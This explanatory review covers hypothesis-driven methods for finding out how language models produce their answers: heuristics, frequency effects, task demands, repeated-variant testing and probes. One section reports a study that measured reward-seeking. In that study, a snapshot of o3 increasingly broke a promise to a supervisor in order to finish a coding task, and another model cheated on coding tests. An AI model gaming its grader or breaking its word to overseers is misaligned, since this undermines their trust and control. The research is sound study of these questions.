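# Hypothesis-Driven Tests of the Mechanisms behind Language Model Capabilities

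## What does it mean to explain how a language model does something?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Its developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps it follows. Those steps are encoded in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts automatically. Researchers can therefore show that a model translates, adds or solves logic puzzles and still not know how it does so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "interpretability gap" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models.

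A capability is something a model can do reliably under stated conditions, such as adding two numbers. A mechanism is the causally organised set of internal parts and steps that produces a behaviour. Explaining how a model does something means identifying the mechanism, and test scores are poor evidence of which mechanism a model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs while one relies on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. Telling them apart requires a hypothesis-driven test, an experiment for which rival explanations predict different results.

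### One answer, several routes

A language model can get a right answer from memory, from a general procedure, or from a heuristic, which is a shortcut that works in common cases but skips the procedure the task calls for. Suppose a model is given the puzzle "Ann is taller than Bea. Bea is taller than Cal. Who is tallest?" It could answer "Ann" by recalling the answer if the puzzle was in its training data, by working out the order of the three people, or by returning the first name in the text regardless of height.

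Swapping the two sentences puts Bea's name first but leaves Ann the tallest, so a model that still answers "Ann" is not using the first-name rule. It may instead be picking the only name that never follows "than", which is Ann in both versions. Rewording the puzzle with "shorter" tests for that rule too, because Ann's name then follows "than".

| Wording | First name in the text | Name that never follows "than" | Order of the three |
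|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Bea. Bea is taller than Cal. | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| Bea is taller than Cal. Ann is taller than Bea. | Bea | Ann | Ann |
| Cal is shorter than Bea. Bea is shorter than Ann. | Cal | Cal | Ann |

Passing all three wordings rules out two shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the model ranks the people by height. The model could instead eliminate the shorter person in each sentence and return the name that is left. That procedure correctly finds the tallest person, but it can't determine who is second tallest of four.

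Psychologists call this transitive inference and have documented it in children, other primates, rodents and birds. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) formalises two ways of doing it. The geometric strategy works out every item's rank in advance, so each question takes one comparison, however far apart the two items are. The algebraic strategy stores no ranks. It starts from one item and walks along the ordering until it reaches the other or runs off the end, so a successful walk between items *d* places apart takes *d* steps. This strategy works on any ordering, while the geometric strategy needs new ranks for each one. The task uses nine items but asks only about the middle seven. This is sensible because an item at either end wins or loses every comparison, so a question about it can be answered without knowing the order of the other items.

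When people and animals judge which of two items ranks higher, they are faster and more accurate if the items are far apart in the ranking. Step-by-step chaining through the items in between predicts the opposite. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) interprets this as a sign that people and animals represent the ranking as positions along a mental line, and reports a similar representation in small networks. When the networks began to generalise beyond the comparisons in their training data, their internal vectors for the items collapsed onto a line, and the items' positions along it matched the hidden ranking. This suggests that the networks use the line to answer, but the two changes only happened at the same time, and showing that the networks do use it would require intervening on the vectors.

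The small networks in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) train only on neighbouring pairs, which does not establish whether the relation is transitive, like "is taller than", or not, like "beat at tennis". A network that does not extend the order to distant pairs has therefore made no mistake about its data, so the paper treats the result as evidence of a learning bias, not of a capability.

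### What a score is evidence of

Memorization is the simplest explanation of a language model's success at a task, so it is a good one to start from. In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) propose treating it as a null hypothesis, which stands until evidence refutes it. They borrow this approach from comparative psychology, where researchers consider reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with more sophisticated abilities. The extreme case is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up replies that its builders wrote in advance. Real networks can memorize a fair amount. When experimenters assigned labels at random to millions of items, so that there was no rule to learn, deep networks still retrieved the right labels. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting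 Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare such success to that of a student who has found the answer key online.

Memorisation cannot explain everything language models do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is bounded. Memorisation could still explain a model's answer to any particular test item, and ruling it out for that item leaves other simple explanations open. If the height puzzle uses three newly coined names, the model cannot have stored the answer, but it could still be using the first-name rule. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic who can accept all of this. This sceptic thinks that models interpolate, which means they handle cases sufficiently like their training examples and become unreliable where training offers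 no support.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how someone does on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Sceptics about language models usually invoke it to discount the models' successes. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that it applies to failures too, since psychologists regularly attribute human errors to lapses of memory or attention rather than a lack of competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model without conversational training, which may be unable to reply in the format that a test of false beliefs requires, yet assign probabilities to the possible completions in a way that shows the relevant competence. Comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants get instructions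 and practice trials and the model gets neither.

Researchers could excuse any failure as a "performance error". Millière and Buckner note that such excuses need independent support, which researchers rarely supply even for humans. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) denies that current models show a meaningful distinction between competence and performance like the one in humans. People struggle with sentences that nest one clause inside another, usually explained as a shortage of working memory rather than a gap in their grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change what a model does with such sentences. This seems fair for a model that answers at once, but less so for models that write out intermediate steps first, since the length of that text is a resource experimenters can vary. The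 false-belief case also suggests that an answer format can hide an ability.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Before a transformer processes text, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3's tokeniser treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this quirk explains much of why models can struggle with multi-digit arithmetic.

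Each token becomes a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the model maintains one running vector at every token position. This is the residual stream. The model then works through a stack of layers, each of which reads from the stream and adds to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step for simplicity, layer ℓ does the following:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

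h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the stream entering the layer, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention part adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components, so researchers can ask what each component contributed.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then uses them to combine information from those positions. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. The units that produce the numbers in the middle are the neurons. An activation is any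 number that the network computes along the way. A single neuron often activates for several unrelated concepts, so many studies look for meaning in directions through the whole vector instead.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model's answer to the height puzzle therefore depends on how the logit for "Ann" compares with those for "Bea" and "Cal". Only attention moves information between positions, so under any hypothesis some attention heads must bring information about the names to the final position. If the model uses the shortcut, the heads bring the information that Ann came first in the text, whereas if it uses the ordering procedure, they bring information about where Ann ranks in height.

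### Levels of explanation

A list of heads and what each one moves would be one kind of explanation, but perhaps not the kind a reader wanted. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, held that one can understand an information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system realises them. For bird flight, aerodynamics belongs to the computational level, patterns of flapping and soaring to the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers to the implementation level. In the height puzzle, the problem is to find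 the tallest person, ranking and elimination are alternative algorithms, and heads and neurons are the implementation.

The computational level yields predictions about how models behave. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, so we would expect them to do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 percent if it was 29. Progress at the algorithmic and implementational levels has been slower. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses Marr's scheme, describes work at these levels as still far from its goal of making sense of everything models do.

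Neural networks also blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as Ku and colleagues concede, and a dispute over a toy task shows why this matters. The task is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and found that slight changes in settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data. Both algorithms in the title place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" adds the angles of the two inputs. The "pizza" averages the two points, and the average lies near the centre of the circle when the inputs are almost opposite each other. The strength of the pizza's intermediate signal therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are, unlike in the clock.

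McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. On their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates spaced around the circle, and the sum of the groups' contributions to the logits singles out the number that fits all the sets. The sets are approximate, so the method works even when the spacing does not divide the circle evenly. They found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and plain multilayer networks.

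Both sides may be right, because whether two networks share a mechanism depends on how finely we describe it. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits compute their features very differently, and compare them to two programs that run the same search method on different data structures.

### Mechanisms and re-descriptions

Millière and Buckner take their notion of mechanism from the philosophy of science. In the second part of their introduction, they say that explaining a phenomenon mechanistically means identifying the parts that produce it, the causal interactions between those parts, and how they are organised. This differs from showing that the phenomenon fits a regularity. For example, it is useful to know that GPT-4 counts better when the answer is a common number, but this doesn't show which parts of the network produce the error. The mechanism in a language model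 is typically a circuit, a connected subset of the network's components. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on its parts and observing what changes in the output.

This account explains why Millière and Buckner reject the familiar argument that language models cannot reason because they only predict the next token, or only multiply matrices. They call this the re-description fallacy. The same reasoning would show that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner say that people who make the argument about prediction overlook the further training that adapts a model to purposes other than predicting text, and confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what it does. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, likewise objects that describing the models this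 way "sells LLMs short". A model predicts the next token whether it is answering questions about baseball or about baking, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the answers differ.

The charge is easy to overuse. It shows that a deflationary description does not settle whether a model reasons, but it is not evidence that the model does. It also does not apply to every argument from design. Complexity theorists have proved that certain transformer architectures cannot solve certain problems without modification, and Millière and Buckner accept these proofs. The deflationary argument, by contrast, lacks evidence that a system fitting the description could not implement the ability in question. Even a complete description does not by itself explain what a model does. One could write out an entire model as a single mathematical function, correct in every detail, and still not know why it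 answered "Ann".

### Cognitive interpretability

People ordinarily explain one another by describing how someone reached an answer, such as by comparing the heights or by guessing. For a language model, this level of explanation lies between a test score and the enormous function the model computes. CogInterp (2025), a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, calls the search for such explanations in neural networks cognitive interpretability. Its stated goal is to describe the cognitive processes between the levels of behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability, much as cognitive science describes what lies between behaviour and neurons. Researchers study how a model performs a task, or how it learned to, in addition to or instead of whether it can.

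This middle level may not exist. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that layers, heads and activation patterns do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory or analogical mapping, and researchers disagree about whether theories of human cognition should constrain the explanations. Placing the field between two others may also suggest too clean a division. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches is misleading at best, because behaviour informs the search for mechanisms throughout.

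CogInterp's *Call for Papers* defined its scope more by the aim of the research than by its method. It invited hypothesis-driven evaluations of high-level behaviour, studies of how heuristics and task demands affect results, and cognitive models fitted to the behaviour of networks. It also invited work on the algorithms behind complex tasks and on how abilities develop in training. It listed several topics as potentially out of scope, including evaluations that make no claim about underlying processes, experiments that use AI models to learn about the human mind, and tools for explaining narrow skills (its example was neurons that activate for prominent monuments). The list also included research on how models refuse unsafe requests, if it did not aim to explain cognition, and studies of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data, unless they tried to connect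 with cognitive theories or with how networks learn their capabilities.

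## How can behaviour alone separate rival explanations?

Outside researchers can usually study the strongest language models only through their answers, because the companies that train them keep the weights secret. Cognitive scientists have worked under a similar restriction for decades, and some of their experiments can be used on models. Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* describes one that researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave to four models that accept images, including GPT-4o. Each model had to find the odd item in a picture. The target was a green dot among red dots in the easy version, and a green L among green Ts and red Ls in the hard version, where neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify it. Adding distractors did not affect accuracy in the easy version but lowered it quickly in the hard one.

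Accuracy fell only in the hard version. The proposed explanation is that the models have trouble keeping track of which colour goes with which shape, which matters only in that version. If the models had trouble with crowded pictures in general, accuracy would have fallen in both versions. People show the same pattern when they have to answer too fast to check the items one at a time.

### Designing the comparison

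With text, such comparisons usually use a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature a hypothesis is about. The height puzzle before and after swapping its sentences is an example.

Editing a text rarely changes only one property. If an experimenter replaces a word, the sentence may also become longer, rarer or less plausible, and any of these could explain why the model's answer changes. Experimenters can match the two versions on such properties, or add a control condition that changes the unwanted property but not the one being tested.

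One pair is never enough, because the two items may differ in some way that nobody noticed. Models' answers are also usually partly random, so experimenters need to ask each question several times. A model may tend to get rewordings of one question right or wrong together, and counting them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. A conclusion about a kind of model, rather than one trained copy, requires testing several separately trained copies. Ananthaswamy reports a proposal to train perhaps 30 versions of a model from different random starting points and publish the range of their scores. This is feasible for small networks, but hardly for the largest models.

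Researchers should also write down beforehand which result would count against each hypothesis. In the height puzzle, an answer of "Ann" after the swap would count against the first-name rule, and "Bea" would count against the ordering procedure. A result that every hypothesis predicts can't distinguish between them, however high the model's score.

### Shortcuts in judging what follows from what

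Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another. By 2019, several neural networks did well on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that the networks relied on three heuristics.

| The premise implies… | Heuristic is right | Heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
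| any unbroken run of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The suspicion was reasonable because 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data fit the first heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the second sentence doesn't, so a network could handle them with another shortcut based on negation.

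McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which the heuristics fail half the time. For each heuristic they wrote five sentence templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns that could plausibly fill either role. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern the templates need, so that unfamiliar verbs could not explain the errors.

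They then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a Google transformer that was among the best models at the time. When the heuristics gave the right answer, the models were almost always right. When the heuristics gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, so the models were going wrong systematically, as the hypothesis predicted, and not just because the items were hard. Crowd workers got only 76 percent right on a sample of HANS, but they did about equally well whether the correct answer was "implied" (75 percent) or "not implied" (77 percent), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

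BERT did not follow just one rule, though. It was right 39 percent of the time on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but never on pairs where the subject and object changed places. A pure word-overlap rule would get both kinds of pair wrong every time.

McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS. The models then did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not solve some items. This suggests that the earlier failures came more from the training data than from the networks' design. But when the added data contained passive sentences only in pairs where the implication fails, BERT misjudged every pair where a passive sentence did imply the other sentence. It had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to assume that a passive sentence never implies the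 other.

*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts and training models to avoid them. It reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores only 9.5 percent on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, compared with 84.6 percent on MNLI. The method raised the HANS score to 54.3 percent, plus or minus nearly 19 points.

Larger models are harder to judge. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave HANS and other inference tests to six base models (models without conversational training) from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Accuracy on HANS was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better with even one. But these accuracies cover all of HANS, and the heuristics give the right answer on half of its pairs. A model that always answers "implied" scores 50 percent, and so does a model that guesses, so a score near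 chance doesn't show which of the two a model is doing.

Newer models still use shortcuts in this kind of task. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models are right more often when word frequencies favour the right answer, and that further training on inference data strengthens this tendency. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) scored 14 models on both whether an argument is valid and whether it is believable. Six models scored above 95 percent on validity, but two small Llama models did better on believability, which suggests that they rely on what sounds plausible.

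### Probability where it should not matter

The training objective can also suggest hypotheses, as it did for GPT-4's letter counting. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that accuracy would be higher when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and when the input is likely text, even where probability is irrelevant to the task. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

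One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the shift is 12 or 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Slips in counting along the alphabet would have produced a few wrong letters, but GPT-4 produced a different fluent sentence. Its first four words have the right lengths, but only "not" is correct.

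The pair is not perfectly matched, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction. A model that confuses the directions therefore still gets the right answer. Comparing likely and unlikely answers avoids this problem because the cipher stays the same. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on several of the comparisons. Pig Latin is a children's word game that rearranges the sounds of each word.

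| What varied | Task | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translating into a common or a rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Output | Decoding a shift cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

These results are hard to explain if GPT-4 simply carries out the procedure. But it also reversed the unlikely lists correctly about half the time, and a model that only guessed likely sentences would hardly ever get an unlikely one exactly right. An imperfect procedure whose results are biased towards likely text fits the data better.

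OpenAI trained a later model, o1, to work through problems in a hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The effect of task frequency seemed to have mostly disappeared, but o1 got nearly everything right on both common and rare tasks, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

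The number of tokens in o1's hidden reasoning provided a second measure of difficulty, much as reaction times do in psychology. For example, o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

Some of the difficulty with rare ciphers may come from the instructions. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested automatically written instructions on models such as GPT-4o and found that they helped more with less common shifts. The instructions may help by spelling out what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. Another possible explanation is that models are biased towards common shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) isolates this bias by giving two small models random letters and asking for the shift. Random letters don't favour any of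 the 26 possible answers, so a stable preference among them must come from the model.

### Failures that come from the test

As the false-belief example showed, a test may demand more than the ability it is supposed to measure. Developmental psychologists call these extra challenges task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tests whether task demands lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones, as they do for younger children compared with older ones. The rival explanation is that weaker models lack the ability and do equally badly however they are tested.

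One study compared more and less demanding ways of testing models in four domains. For number analogies and trick questions, the more demanding test required the model to write the answer, while the less demanding one only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on a fixed list. For grammar, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability. They tested prediction of a passage's last word in a similar way. The 13 models had 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and none had conversational training.

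For three of the domains, Hu and Frank measured the effect of task demands as a difference in log odds, where *p* is the share of correct answers:

gap = ln(*p*_low / (1 − *p*_low)) − ln(*p*_high / (1 − *p*_high))

Here "low" and "high" refer to the method's demands. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent counts as much as a rise from 90 to about 93 percent, which makes weak and strong models easier to compare. For word prediction, the measure was the difference in log probability instead.

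The gap generally shrank as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, more narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model on analogies and word prediction throughout its training, and the less demanding method revealed both abilities earlier. A researcher who used only the more demanding method could therefore mistake a model's growing skill at taking the test for a new ability.

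The trick questions show that the easier method can also mislead. In one example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. The small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred other, stranger answers to both by a much wider margin. A test that offers only the right and tempting answers would make the models appear to have an ability they probably don't have.

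### Successes that do not repeat

A single correct answer is weak evidence of a capability, because a capability requires reliable success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but are meant to require the same reasoning and be equally difficult. Each model answered every question six times.

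The strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each. If *c_j* is the number of correct answers in the six tries at version *j*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, then:

family score = C(*c*₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(*c*₄, 4)/C(6, 4)

This measure is harsh. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers gets five out of six tries right on the version with the mistake, so its score for the family is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

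The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8 percent. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8 to 92.4 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent, and refusals to answer accounted for about four points of that drop.

Requiring sixteen successes in a row lowers any score short of perfect, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the size of the drop. A model that lacked the ability a family tests should fail several of the family's four versions. But among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures in only one version, and the model got the other three right every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability.

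This may be too generous. About half of the shortfall in the family scores came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which doesn't look like an occasional slip. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed answers. That variant probably differs from the others in some way that affects the models, even though the human reviewers saw the same task. One correct answer in sixteen tries is also weak evidence that a model has an ability.

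Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which helps to separate two kinds of failure. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones. Extra reasoning seems to help a model carry out a procedure correctly, but not to help much when the model has misread the picture. A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed 73 percent of them to errors of visual perception. In another 8 percent, the tested model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed. Tests with altered maths problems and puzzles are also designed to detect this kind of error.

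Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. We also don't know how people would do on the strict measure, because the human testers, who got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, had one try each and never saw the variants.

### Testing for a motive

Behavioural tests can also address what a model is trying to achieve. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might aim to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second aim reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The two aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

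Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. Both copies then write code. If *R* is the share of programs that use single quotes, the measure is:

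Δ = logit *R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − logit *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

The logit is the log odds, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). A positive Δ means that the model's choices follow the grader.

Several details of the design rule out simpler explanations. The documents describe what each party rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the test. They set two parties against each other because changing beliefs about only one had failed in earlier trials, where the models treated that party's preference as a clue to what the others wanted.

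The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

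They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The tendency to follow the grader's preferred coding style grew over the run. In a second experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

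| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot might have absorbed the documents better. If so, it should also have reacted more strongly to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, but in the coding-style experiment the gaps for those conflicts stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The documents about the grader might also have been more convincing. That could bias any single measurement, but it doesn't easily explain the change between snapshots, because both learned from the same documents.

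Training on the documents may also have altered the models in unintended ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the altered models with the originals. After training on either set of documents, the early snapshot broke fewer promises, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The trend comes from only one training run.

Even if we accept the result, we don't fully know the model's motive. It might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader. The difference would matter once the grader could no longer influence the model, since a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

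### Where behaviour runs out

Researchers can only try a limited number of inputs, and two mechanisms may produce the same answers on all of them. Sometimes a better question separates the mechanisms, like the one about the second tallest of four people, but researchers have to think of the rival explanation before they can design that question.

In other cases, no question can separate the explanations. When the "clock" and "pizza" networks for modular addition both always get the sum right, we can't tell them apart by their answers. The length of a model's written reasoning can provide a further clue, as it did with o1, because one procedure may need more steps than another. Length doesn't help with a model that answers immediately, since it passes every input through the same number of layers.

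Behaviour alone also doesn't show why a model fails. BERT got every HANS pair with a swapped subject and object wrong. Yet earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen therefore thought that BERT probably had the information it needed, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how that information affects inference. To test this, researchers would need to look for the information inside the network and check whether changing it changes the answer.

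## How do researchers test whether a model uses information found inside it?

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspect that BERT's activations distinguish subjects from objects, but that BERT does not use the distinction when it judges inferences. Researchers usually test whether activations contain such a distinction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Testing whether the model uses the distinction requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and observing what happens to the output.

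### What a probe can show

To probe for subjects and objects, researchers run many sentences through the model, record its activations at each noun and label each record "subject" or "object". They train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and predicts the label with the highest sum. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, so it can also detect more complicated patterns.

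Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses information theory to explain what a probe's success proves. Let *Z* be the property, *h* the activations, H the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and *L* the probe's expected loss on new examples. The information that the activations carry about the property is then:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − *L*

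If subjects and objects are equally common, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the distinction. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better probe might have succeeded.

None of this shows that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to reading the ripples after block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out which word the letters spelled, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. Also, if the activations preserve everything in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can itself learn to do any task from them, including grammatical analysis that the model never carries out.

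### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example is labelling parts of speech. In the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. No rule of English predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is:

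selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, and on an untrained network that takes ELMo's basic word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
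| ELMo, layer 1 | Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large multilayer probe predicts arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 percent accuracy. Shrinking the probe removes much of this problem and barely lowers its accuracy on real labels. Selectivity can also change how we compare layers, since layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy but layer 2 has much higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps a probe guess the part of speech.

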